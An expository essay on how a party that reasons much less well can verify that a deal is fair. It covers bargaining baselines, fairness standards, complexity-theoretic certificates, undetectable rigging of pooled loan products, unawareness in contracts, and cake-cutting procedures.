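# Agreements that a much less capable party can verify are fair

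## What it means to check that a deal is fair

Two parties to a negotiation rarely reason equally well about what they are signing. When the gap is large, one of them may agree to terms whose consequences it cannot work out, and it has little reason to trust the other's assurance that the terms are fair unless there is some way to test it. Economists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have all worked on parts of this problem. Here, the "stronger side" is the party that reasons better about the deal, and the "weaker side" is the party that reasons worse. Neither term refers to wealth or legal power, so a rich client can be the weaker side when negotiating with an expert who has little money.

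Suppose a solar contractor offers a homeowner a twenty-five-year agreement to put panels on her roof and sell her the electricity. The price depends on an inflation index, the local tariff and about thirty conditions covering repairs, late payment, early exit and sale of the house. The agreement is sixty pages long. She might be unable to judge whether it is fair for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

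She may lack facts that the contractor has, such as records of how often this model of panel fails. The contractor can close this gap by giving her the records.

A client may lack the computing power to check that a deal is fair. Suppose the contractor gives her every record and states every term, but the conditions refer to one another, so what she pays depends on which of them occur together. Thirty events that may or may not happen give just over a billion combinations, and checking one per second would take her 34 years. More disclosure wouldn't help, because she already has all the facts. Cognitive asymmetry is a gap like this in the parties' ability to work out what terms imply.

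Or there may be a contingency she has never thought of. For example, the roof may need replacing in year twelve, and the contract doesn't specify who pays to take the panels down and put them back. She never considered this possibility, which economists call unawareness and distinguish from judging an event unlikely. She therefore cannot ask about it, and no amount of calculation over the thirty listed conditions will reveal it.

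Whether the contractor brings up the roof depends on what it stands to gain. *Partial Awareness* (2018) formally models contracts between parties who lack some of the relevant concepts, and it allows for a party that would rather leave out a clause than alert the other side to the issue. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) examines when experts disclose such things to a client who offers them a menu of contracts without knowing their costs. If the only possible costs she has not thought of are higher than the ones she has considered, all the experts with those costs tell her, because otherwise her menu has no contract worth accepting. If the only ones she has not thought of are lower, no expert tells her.

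The better-informed party does not always gain by keeping quiet, though. In a 2013 model by Auster, summarised in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024), an employer knows of events that the worker has not thought of and that carry information about what the worker did. The employer has to weigh the profit from keeping quiet against the benefit of using those events to set incentives. The weaker party also has some protection because, as *Partial Awareness* points out, people can be aware that there is something they are unaware of. A homeowner in that position can ask for a clause that puts every unlisted cost on the contractor, and it will cover the roof even if she has never thought of it. But the contractor, who has thought of the roof, will set the price of that clause.

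### Surplus and the two baselines

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the owner of an old television would sell it for $50 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $100. They settle on $75. The seller receives $25 more than the television is worth to him, and the buyer pays $25 less than it is worth to her. The surplus, the total gain from the deal compared with no deal, is therefore $50. It is the same at any price between $50 and $100, and the price affects only how the surplus is divided.

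Each side's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. In this sale, the seller keeps his television and the buyer keeps her money. The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have had if they had never met. Here the disagreement point and the baseline are identical, which is probably why people so often confuse them.

An even split of the surplus can leave one party worse off than if the two had never met, because the encounter itself can change what each party gets if the talks fail. Suppose a television is worth $100 to the buyer and $50 to the seller, and the buyer has paid a $40 deposit that she forfeits if the talks fail. Failure would now leave her at minus $40 and him at plus $40. She will therefore accept any total price up to $140, including the deposit, and he will accept nothing under $90. The surplus is still $50, and an even split sets the total price at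 $115, so each side gains $25 over its disagreement point. Nobody has lied, and she is right to sign, since she would lose more if the talks failed. But she has paid $115 for a television worth $100 to her, which leaves her $15 worse off than if she had never answered the advertisement.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) states that bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. If one party can harm the other, the other's disagreement point can be worse than what it had to begin with. The paper makes this point about bargaining in general, then applies it to a model of humans and AI.

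Philosophers who ground morality in agreement among self-interested people hold that it is irrational to comply with a division that makes one worse off, but they disagree about the baseline for comparison. David Gauthier uses non-interaction. *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) instead defends using the situation in which the parties fail to agree, and adds that the choice of baseline can be a matter of life and death. Theorists also differ on how hostile that situation would be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of contractarian theories.

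The disagreement point seems the right comparison for someone deciding whether to sign today, because the deposit is gone if she refuses. The no-interaction baseline helps her decide whether to open talks at all, and judge whether the relationship as a whole has done her any good. It is also easier to know, because it is often close to how she lived before the talks began, which she can remember. To know the disagreement point, she has to forecast what would happen if the talks collapsed, including what the other side would do. A stronger side can predict its own conduct better than she can, and can also change it.

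### Standards of fairness and what each one requires a party to know

The least demanding standard is that a deal should be better than no deal. A party can check this using only its own disagreement point and its own valuation of the terms. A contract that leaves a party worse off than no deal is individually irrational. Meeting the standard reveals little about how a deal divides the surplus. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a worker with nowhere else to go needs $2 an hour to subsist, and an employer who gains $10 an hour from the work pays $3. The worker can confirm that $3 is better than $2 without seeing the employer's books, but the employer keeps $7 of the $8 surplus.

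Even this standard is demanding for the homeowner, because she cannot compute what the contract is worth to her. But she may be able to confirm a guarantee, the least she can get under the agreement whatever the contractor does. If the guarantee alone is better than her disagreement point, she can sign without valuing the rest.

When two parties are dividing a set of assets, each can ask for at least half by its own valuation. This is the standard behind the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. Say two partners are winding up a business, and one values the premises at 60 and the client list at 40. If she takes the premises, she gets more than half by her own valuation, however her partner values them. But she needs to know everything that is being divided. If there is also a patent that she would value at 50, and nobody has mentioned it, she gets only 60 out of 150, or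 40 per cent.

A party is free of envy if she would not swap her share for anyone else's. To check this, she must know what the others receive, but she applies only her own values. If two people divide everything and the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts, she is free of envy exactly when she gets at least half of the total as she values it. Among three people, being free of envy is stricter than getting a third, because she might receive a share she values at 34 out of 100 and still envy another party whose share she values at 60.

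An equal division of the gains requires the most knowledge to check, because she has to compare her gain with the other side's. The television buyer can confirm that she is $25 up at a price of $75, but she has to trust that the seller is also $25 up. If he would accept $50 but says $70, the "even" price becomes $85. She then gains $15 and believes he does too, when he actually gains $35.

John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem (1950) requires the same information. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. For the television, that product is (price − 50) × (100 − price), which peaks at $75, the same price that equal division gives. The two rules can differ when the sides cannot freely transfer money. If the only possible agreements give gains of 10 and 10 or gains of 30 and 8, equal division selects the first, while Nash's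 rule selects the second because its product is 240 rather than 100.

Either division can be disputed as an account of fairness. A hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, and most people think the seller has taken unfair advantage of her. Yet if she would have paid $100,000 to stay alive, she keeps $99,000 of the surplus and the seller gets less than $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the hiker as a counterexample to the idea that lopsided shares explain every case of exploitation. So a party that could check for an equal split still wouldn't know whether the deal was fair in every sense that matters to people. It would know whether the split was equal, and the homeowner can't currently establish anything that definite.

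### Terms, procedure and performance

The homeowner can also choose what to inspect. She can read the terms to see what the sixty pages commit her to. She can examine the procedure that produced them, such as whether several contractors bid, or whether she was free to pick from options that the contractor had to price before knowing her choice. Philosophers draw a related distinction between unfairness in what the parties agree to (substantive) and unfairness in how they came to agree (procedural). Or she can check, years later, whether the contractor did what it promised.

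A weaker party can check that a deal is fair by checking the procedure that produced it instead of the terms. When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the chooser does not need to know why the cutter cut where he did. A mechanism is a fixed set of rules that turns the parties' statements or moves into an outcome. If the rules are short and their effect is provable, the weaker party can study them once and does not need to check each outcome.

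A deal with good terms, reached by a fair procedure, can still be performed unfairly. A contractor might replace a working part and bill for it, and a homeowner who cannot tell a working part from a broken one will not find out. Economists call such a service a credence good, because the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether she needed it.

Her check must end in accepting or rejecting the deal, and either answer can be wrong. Computer scientists call a check complete if it accepts the deals that meet the standard, and sound if it rejects the deals that fail, whatever the other side says or shows in their favour. A useful check needs a good measure of both, since she could make it sound by refusing every contract, which would lose all the surplus, or complete by signing everything. Both properties also depend on the standard chosen, so a check that is sound for "better than no deal" will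 still accept the $3 wage.

A low error rate protects the weaker party less when the stronger party writes the contract. Suppose the homeowner's check wrongly passes one bad contract in a thousand. She could accept that if contracts arrived at random, but a contractor who understands her check will look for a bad contract that passes and offer her that one. Against a stronger party, soundness has to hold for the worst contract anyone could write, or the check has to include something the stronger party cannot predict. For example, the homeowner could wait until the text is final and then choose at random which parts to examine.

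### Why checking can be easier than finding

A much less capable party can hope to check a deal only because checking an answer often takes far less reasoning than finding it. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number that is the product of two large primes, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that RSA-260 belongs to a series of challenge numbers that exist to gauge the security of RSA encryption. Gudipati (2026) prints the larger factor in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, and anyone with a computer can divide RSA-260 by it and confirm that there is no remainder. The printed factor is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a claim quick to check even when the claim was hard to find.

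A method is "quick" in the technical sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If the power is two, doubling the length of a contract quadruples the work. Going through every combination of events is much slower, because each added condition doubles the work. With thirty conditions, a laptop can easily check the homeowner's billion combinations, so a simple program would close her computing gap. With a hundred conditions, a machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need about forty trillion years.

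NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time. "Is there some combination of events in which I pay more than $40,000?" is such a question, provided that the bill for any given combination is easy to compute. If the answer is yes, somebody can show her such a combination and she can compute the bill herself. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is it true that I never pay more than $40,000?" belongs there, because a single combination in which she pays more refutes it.

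Some questions belong to both classes. One example is whether a number has a factor below a given size. Such a factor proves that the answer is yes, and the complete list of prime factors can prove that it is no. For contracts whose conditions interact freely, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that there is no trap. A friend who spots a trap can prove it to the weaker party in a minute, but an honest contractor may have no comparably short way to prove that a contract contains none.

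The hardest questions in each class are called "complete" (NP-complete, coNP-complete), and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for the whole class. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, and America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved on 29 November 2026. Completeness describes the worst case, so a particular contract, or a whole trade's standard form, may be easy to check even though the general problem is not.

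A certificate proves only the statement it certifies, so someone has to check that this statement is the one that matters. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, contrasts two cases. For an attack on a weakened version of the HAWK signature scheme, the finders can share their code and anyone can watch it recover keys. For a subtler speed-up against the AES cipher, a proof in the checking language Lean can help, but human experts often still have to read the theorem and judge whether it states the intended claim. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked one prominent result this way and found that the Lean statement was correct but gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem.

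This result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI announced it on 26 October 2026 and published its model's proof along with a version in Lean that a computer can check. The refutation does not make P equal to NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), and so far it has little practical effect. Szeider calculated that the paper's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could ever store. Refuting the hypothesis undermines any argument that relied on it to show that some kind of contract is hard to check, but does not affect arguments that assumed only that P and NP differ.

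Hardness can also help the weaker party. Many schemes for binding a stronger party use cryptography, which works only while that party cannot solve some problem that everyone believes is hard. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. But the flaws had been there all along, and a party that relies on such cryptography against a much better reasoner has to allow for the possibility that the reasoner will find the next flaw first.

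## Proofs that some unfair terms cannot be detected

A buyer can be unable to value a contract even if it is public and only a few lines long. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller creates the number by multiplying two large primes. A smaller version could use 7,019 × 5,683 = 39,888,977. Ignoring the trivial factors (1 and the number itself), that contract would pay if unemployment were 3 or 9 per cent. The seller knows both digits and can price the contract from an ordinary economic forecast. The buyer must first find the factors, which no existing computer could do for the 1,000-digit number by any known method.

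The seller doesn't need to reason better than the buyer, who might be a large investment bank. Multiplying numbers is easy and factoring the product is hard, so the seller, who chooses the factors, has the advantage. The buyer in this example can refuse to sign until the seller hands over the factors. The example also depends on factoring staying hard. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported rumours in late November 2026 that an AI company had found a much faster method. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed days later may not involve factoring. Arora and colleagues use factoring only as an illustration, and their main result relies on a different problem.

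### How a seller can hide bad loans in plain view

The result builds on the "lemons" problem that George Akerlof described in 1970. If a working used car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is worthless, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars may then refuse to sell. The lemon cost is the value lost because buyers fear that the seller has included bad items, or fail to detect them.

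Banks can reduce this cost by pooling mortgages. Suppose a bank has 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing, with a 10 per cent chance of default. It sells the right to the first $80 million that comes in and keeps the riskier remainder. If the defaults are independent, the chance that more than twenty borrowers default is below one in a thousand, so the buyer hardly needs to know which mortgages are bad.

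A large bank has too many loans for a single pool, so it chooses which loans go into which pool. In the model of Arora and colleagues, the bank holds loans in N classes, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has a 50% chance of default. In a lemon class, every loan defaults. Buyers know there are between 0 and 2n lemon classes, with every number equally likely, but only the bank knows which classes they are. The bank sorts the loans into M products, each with D loans from D different classes, and everyone can see which loans are in each product. In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum unless its defaults exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing.

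An example with invented numbers shows how much the sorting matters. Suppose a million classes of 1,000 loans each are sorted into 100,000 products of 10,000 loans each, and 1,000 of the classes are lemons. A product with no lemons has 5,000 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the threshold is 5,200 defaults, such a product fails about once in 30,000 times.

If the bank sold the loans without pooling, the lemons would reduce the expected yield by 0.1 per cent. If it pools them at random, each product gets about ten lemons. Half of those would have defaulted anyway, so average defaults per product rise by five, to 5,005, and about one product in 21,000 fails. The expected loss from the lemons is then below 0.002 per cent, because the five extra defaults are far fewer than the chance variation in each product's defaults.

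But a bank that knows which loans are lemons can put 600 of them into each of about 1,670 products. Average defaults in those products rise to 5,300, and about 98 per cent of the products fail. The bank needs to choose only 6 per cent of the loans in each product. Chance moves the number of defaults by an amount proportional to the square root of D, so a shift of a few times that square root is enough to cross the threshold. In a shorter account for *Communications of the ACM*, also titled *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the four researchers compare this to an election in which a bloc about the size of the square root of the number of voters can swing the result if everyone else votes at random.

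The buyers now lose about 1.6 per cent of the portfolio's value, sixteen times what the lemons would have cost them without pooling. When a rigged product fails, the buyer also loses the income from the 9,400 sound loans in it, and the bank keeps that income.

Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost of a portfolio as its expected yield with no lemons minus its expected yield with 2n lemon classes, placed wherever they help the seller most. Dropping constant and logarithmic factors, they obtain these costs:

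| What the bank sells | Random pooling | Rigged pooling that buyers cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without pooling | n | n |
| Products that pay all or nothing | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
| Products whose payment falls gradually past the threshold | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) |
| An all-or-nothing product made of all-or-nothing products | close to 0 | N/4 |

The second row assumes that N is much larger than M but much smaller than M√D. The lemon cost is then below n with random pooling and above n with rigged pooling. When payments fall gradually, rigging still raises the lemon cost but never above n, because each default costs the buyers at most the value of one loan. So the lemon cost exceeds n, the worst case without pooling, only when the contract has a cliff edge. Arora and colleagues argue that many contracts have one in practice, since even a small loss can trigger a rating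 downgrade or a lawsuit.

### Why the buyer cannot find the trap

A buyer with unlimited computing power would catch the bank without knowing which classes are lemons. It would check whether each possible group of 1,000 classes is over-represented in some set of products. Random sorting almost never produces such a pattern, so finding one would prove tampering, and finding none would show that the portfolio is safe to buy. In the example, the number of groups to check has more than 3,400 digits.

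Quicker tests do catch crude rigging. In the example, two products share about 100 classes by chance, give or take 10, while two rigged products would share about 450, so a buyer who counted the overlaps would spot the rigged products at once. To avoid detection, the bank has to rig fewer products or have more lemon classes to spread among them, until the extra overlaps are too small to distinguish from chance variation. Arora and colleagues checked the fast tests known at the time, including overlap counts and a more powerful optimisation method called semidefinite programming, and found a wide range of traps that none of the tests could detect.

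Their proof assumes that no other fast test can do better. To state the assumption, draw a line from each product to every class it contains. The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell two kinds of diagram apart. In the first, each product has D classes chosen at random. In the second, someone has picked m products and 2n classes at random. Each of the m products gets d classes from the chosen group and D − d at random, and the other products get D at random as before. The assumption is that no polynomial-time method can tell the two kinds apart with any fixed advantage over guessing, as long as the sizes grow in the following way:

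- N becomes negligible compared with MD, so that each class appears in many products.
- (md²/n)² becomes negligible compared with MD²/N, which keeps the extra overlaps within the noise.
- n and m grow at least as fast as N and M raised to some power above one half.
- d is about √D, up to logarithmic factors.

This assumption is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ. It would be false if P equalled NP, because a trap can be checked quickly once it is pointed out. It could also be false if P and NP differ, because it requires typical cases to be hard, while that conjecture concerns only the hardest cases. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the magazine version, says that a realistic model requires this less standard assumption, which may prove false. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest form consistent with the algorithms known at the time. A moderately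 better algorithm would reduce the hidden losses but not eliminate them.

The bank has an advantage only because buyers don't know which classes are lemons and have limited computing power. If they knew, they could count the lemons in each product, and with unlimited computing power they wouldn't need to know. Hiring a cleverer adviser doesn't help, since the assumption rules out every fast method of detection. The bank would lose its advantage if it could be made to disclose its lemons truthfully, but a buyer who cannot identify lemons has no direct way to check the disclosure.

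### Proving innocence, and proving guilt afterwards

A car dealer can offer a warranty, but an honest bank, like the honest solar contractor, has no known short way to prove that there is no trap. Arora and colleagues connect this to the belief that NP and coNP differ. Recent evidence comes from a related problem about cliques, which are groups of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (de Rezende, Engström and colleagues, 2026) shows that in restricted proof systems, any proof that a random graph has no large clique must be exponentially long. Whether some other kind of proof could be short remains open.

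Buyers who cannot tell rigged portfolios from honest ones will assume the worst, and honest sellers pay for it. Arora and colleagues work out an example in which a seller has an average number of lemons and values a dollar of loans at 90 cents in cash. They measure its loss as a share of what the portfolio would be worth with no lemons:

- 6.23 per cent if it sells the loans without pooling
- about 1 per cent if it can put everything into one well-designed pool
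- 2.34 per cent if it sells many products to buyers with unlimited computing power
- 8.54 per cent if it sells the same products to buyers with ordinary computers
- 9 per cent if it sells nothing at all

With ordinary buyers, then, this seller is worse off if it pools, so it has its own reason to want a check that works.

One possible safeguard is for a trusted public body to supply the random numbers that decide which loan goes into which pool. The contract could also fine the seller if anyone ever finds a trap. Arora and colleagues see difficulties with both, because sellers often have to satisfy other constraints when they build pools, and a trap could arise without their knowledge. A buyer could then search for one just to collect the fine. If the fine equalled the price, a buyer who knew of a trap could wait to see how the product performed before deciding whether to undo the deal. Arora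 and colleagues suggest changing the payment formula so that a few bad loans cannot determine the payout. David Zuckerman later designed derivatives that keep the ordinary form of payment and resist tampering through the way the loans are pooled.

In the simplest model, the buyer can at least prove the tampering after the losses occur. Every loan in a lemon class defaults, which practically never happens in a good class, so the buyer can tell which classes were lemons and look up where the bank put them.

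The answer changes if lemons look more like ordinary bad luck. Suppose the default rate of a good class can be anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and that of a lemon class anything from 50 to 80 per cent. Lemons default more often on average (65 per cent against 50), but half of the good classes fall in the same range as the lemons. If the threshold is also low enough for many honest products to fail, the buyer can no longer tell from the failures which products the bank rigged. Arora and colleagues show that finding the trap is then still hard after the losses, provided that a related search problem is hard beforehand. This result needs a separate assumption and a slightly different way of generating the portfolio. It is also weaker than the magazine version suggests, because the buyer might be able to tell that something is wrong with the portfolio but not locate the trap. Being unable to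 locate it could still matter in court, where a buyer would presumably have to point to particular products.

Arora and colleagues assume that loans in different classes default independently, that an honest seller pools loans at random, and that the seller offers every product on the same terms. They extend the main results to a more realistic statistical model of defaults, but note that real banks try to diversify their pools instead of sorting at random. Their formulas describe very large portfolios and are hard to compare with the sizes that banks use. The model is not evidence that any bank rigged its products in this way before the crisis of 2007–09, and they accept that faulty pricing models were probably to blame for the crisis. They expect an empirical test to be difficult, partly because there is no public record of the trades. They prove that full disclosure of a contract's structure,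 together with a correct model of the risks, may not be enough to protect a buyer.

### Whether the hardness assumption still holds

The assumption appears to have survived, although the case for it has become less clear-cut. Researchers have studied the planted clique problem, a close relative, in more detail. In a random graph with a million points, an exhaustive search can detect a hidden clique of a little over 40 points. According to *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025), all known polynomial-time tests fail if the clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of points, here 1,000. Cryptographers still rely on this gap. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025) built a public-key encryption scheme that is secure if a strong form of the planted clique conjecture and one other conjecture are true.

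The difficulty of finding a dense subgraph depends on the sizes involved, which is why the assumption has so many conditions. For example, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) describes a range of sizes in which picking out the points with unusually many connections is enough.

Much of the evidence that the remaining cases are hard comes from ruling out restricted classes of algorithms, as *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) explains. One such class is "low-degree" tests, which compute a fairly simple polynomial from the graph, for instance by counting small patterns. When all such tests fail, researchers often infer that every fast method that tolerates some noise will fail too. Recent papers cast doubt on this inference as a general rule. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* refutes one version of it, and *Rigorous Low-Degree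 Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites another 2026 paper that, according to its title, refutes the polynomial-time version. Neither refutation provides a method for finding dense subgraphs, but both make the failure of low-degree tests weaker evidence that the remaining cases are hard.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists forty groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. None of the forty headings concerns planted cliques or planted dense subgraphs. Their absence is weak evidence that these problems are hard, since nobody has said how much effort the model spent on them.

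The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month does not break the assumption. The hypothesis concerned exponential time and the hardest cases of 3-SAT, whereas Arora and colleagues' assumption concerns polynomial time and typical cases of a different problem, and they did not derive it from the hypothesis. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT and its variants with longer clauses in less than exponential time, but not in polynomial time. He adds that it gives nothing new for some other famous problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large.

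The refutation removes the support for some results about searching. If the hypothesis had been true, the time needed to find a clique of k points would have grown roughly like the size of the graph raised to a power proportional to k, so trying every group of k points would have been close to the best possible method. Fortnow points out that this may still be the case, but the hypothesis no longer supports it. A weaker side looking for a small trap in a large contract can therefore hope for a better method, though nobody has yet found one.

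The new algorithm changes little for practical checking. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use. P versus NP also remains open. But the algorithm does bear on how much confidence to place in the planted dense subgraph assumption. Theorists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis since 1999 largely because nobody could find a faster algorithm, and the planted dense subgraph assumption rests on much the same kind of evidence.

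### Contingencies that the weaker side has not thought of

All of this concerns a buyer who can see every term. The homeowner who never thought about replacing her roof has a different problem, which she could try to solve by thinking harder before she signs. Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009) models such thinking as an effort that a party can choose to make. A buyer and a seller start with a standard design that they know may be wrong, but they don't know what the right one would be. If the buyer discovers the right design before signing, the contract can specify it. Otherwise, the seller can charge her for the change later.

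Suppose there is a one in five chance that the standard layout of the solar panels is wrong. Correcting it after installation would cost the contractor $1,000, but leaving it uncorrected would cost the homeowner $4,000, so he can charge her $4,000. He therefore expects to earn $600 from such corrections, and competition makes him take $600 off his initial price. If she signs without thinking, she saves $600 now and pays an average of $800 later, so the risk of a wrong layout costs her $200.

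Suppose that $500 worth of effort would be certain to reveal any fault. If the contractor expects her to make that effort, he offers no discount, and she ends up $500 out of pocket instead of $200. She would do better to promise not to think, but he has no reason to believe her, because even with the discount she could gain $180 on average by thinking. She would keep the $600 discount whenever the layout was right and avoid the $4,000 charge whenever it was wrong. A contract can therefore be wastefully complete. Here she spends $500 to prevent corrections that would have cost only $200 on average, because she also wants to avoid the contractor's mark-up, which only transfers money between them.

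The argument assumes that the homeowner knows how likely a fault is and what it would cost her, even though she doesn't know what it is. It also assumes that the price reflects the contractor's later profit. A homeowner who has no idea that layouts can be wrong will think too little, and a contractor without competitors can keep both the mark-up and the $600. Tirole's model gives a reason to doubt that longer contracts are always safer, but it cannot show that people facing a much stronger party read too carefully.

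The stronger side can also mention things the weaker side has missed. In Sarah Auster's 2013 model of an employer and a less aware worker, the employer's best contract reveals events that are unlikely but highly informative about how hard the worker tried.

For example, a courier might expect $1,000 for a season's work under a contract that pays nothing in any situation it does not list. The warehouse has a 20 per cent chance of closing, whatever the courier does. Staying silent about this saves the employer $200 on average, because a courier who knew would ask for more pay. The van has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching fire, almost always because of carelessness. Staying silent about that saves only $1, while mentioning it lets the employer withhold pay after a fire, which gives the courier a reason to be careful. The employer therefore has good reason to mention only the fire.

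A worker who takes a detailed contract as a sign of openness can therefore be misled, since it can omit the risks that matter most to her. However, the model assumes a single employer who knows everything and a worker who takes the contract at face value. It leaves out rival employers who might gain by warning her, and colleagues who remember the last closure. People also hear most often about likely events, so the model cannot be used to estimate how many of these real workers miss.

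A worker or homeowner who suspects that she is missing something can use a cruder rule and refuse any offer that looks too good to be true, without working out what she has missed. Suppose a homeowner knows that an honest contractor needs at least $20,000 to break even on the terms as she understands them. If somebody offers her the same terms for $15,000, he must expect to recover the other $5,000 somehow, perhaps from an event she has not considered.

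The rule limits the bait that a contractor can use, but he can still hide a charge. If the charge is worth $6,000 to him, he can ask for $20,500, which looks normal, and make $6,500. If every contractor hides the same charge, competition may push all their prices below $20,000, and then under the rule she must go without panels. The rule also assumes that nobody can do the work for less than she believes. A much more capable contractor may have found a way to do it for $14,000, and by refusing his offer she would lose a genuine bargain of $5,000. She will make this mistake more often as the gap in capability grows, because she will know less about what the other side can do. The rule also offers no protection against the rigged loan portfolio, since the bank can sell it at the same price as an honest one.

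## Terms that guarantee the weaker side a minimum

If the terms limit how much the weaker side can lose from the stronger side's choices, she does not need to predict those choices. Researchers have found such terms for dividing assets, for paying someone whose methods she does not understand, and for buying loans from a seller who knows which ones are bad.

### Divide and choose

Suppose the partner who values the premises at 60 and the client list at 40 is dividing them with a partner who values them at 30 and 70. They can split the premises by floor and the list by client. The second partner divides everything into two shares, and the first takes the one she prefers. The shares are worth 100 to her in total, so at least one must be worth 50 or more. She therefore gets at least half by her own valuation, however he divides them, and she can confirm this by adding up her own values.

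How much more than half she gets depends on what he knows. If he knows nothing about her values, he is safest making the two shares equal by his own values, because she may take either. He could put five sevenths of the client list in one share and everything else in the other. She takes the second, which is worth about 71 to her, leaving him a share worth exactly 50 to him. *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2007) says that, in general, a divider who doesn't know the chooser's preferences can guarantee himself only half, while the chooser can usually get more.

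If he knows her values, he can offer five sixths of the premises as one share and the rest as the other, so that each is worth 50 points to her. He adds a little floor space to the first share so that she takes it, and keeps a sixth of the premises and the whole client list, which are worth 75 to him. If she had instead received all the premises and one eleventh of the clients, each of them would have valued their own share at about 63.6. She still gets her guaranteed minimum, but about 13.6 points less than she would have received under that equal division.

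Nothing she can check reveals the shortfall. If the other partner had valued the premises at 60 and the client list at 40, as she does, he could have offered the same two shares because they were equal to him too. The only equal division would then have been 50 each. She would have seen the same offer and valued it the same way. So she can verify that she has half, but she would have to know his values to tell whether half is an equal share of the gains.

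She could ask him for them. In the Adjusted Winner procedure, which Brams designed with Alan Taylor, each side spreads 100 points over the assets. Each asset goes first to whoever gave it more points, and then the side that is ahead hands over part of an asset until the totals match. If both partners report honestly, each gets 63.6 points. But if he knows that she will report 60 for the premises and 40 for the client list, he can report 59 and 41. He still receives the client list but appears to be well behind, so she must hand over about 16 per cent of the premises. He ends up with 74.8 points by his real values, and she gets 50.4 by hers. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) points out that a party who answers such a procedure truthfully gets what it considers fair even if everyone else lies, which is true here if "fair" means at least half.

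A divider who doesn't know the chooser's values can learn them if the same division keeps coming up. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties who divide an identical resource each round with a single cut. If the chooser always takes the side she prefers, each choice reveals which side of the cut contains her halfway point, where she would value both sides equally. The divider can halve the remaining range each time, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of the whole. After that he can leave her almost exactly half by her own valuation and keep the rest.

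The chooser can resist by being less predictable. Brânzei and colleagues prove that she has a strategy that keeps the divider's average close to half in the long run, while her own average after T rounds is at least half minus 1/√T, or 49 per cent after 10,000 rounds. But if both sides end up near 50 per cent when each could have had 63.6, she has made the outcome equal by destroying part of the surplus.

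Allowing more cuts can favour the divider. Suppose the chooser mainly wants the middle of a strip of land and the divider mainly wants the ends. With one cut, he has to give up one end along with much of the middle, but with two he can offer her the middle and keep both ends. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) shows that extra cuts also make her values harder to learn. If he may divide the land in any way, he can't learn them quickly with any deterministic strategy, even when she always takes the piece she prefers. A limit of one cut therefore reduces what he can take but helps him learn her values. The limit probably suits her best when he already knows her preferences from another source.

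The proof that she gets half assumes that a share is worth the sum of its parts. Suppose the business owns machines that are useless to her without their moulds. If he puts all the machines in one share and all the moulds in the other, neither share is worth anything to her. She would be safer as the divider, because she could put half the machines and their moulds in each share. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (2019) proves a general version. The first divider can secure the worse share in the division that suits her best, while anyone else can secure only the better share in the division that suits them worst.

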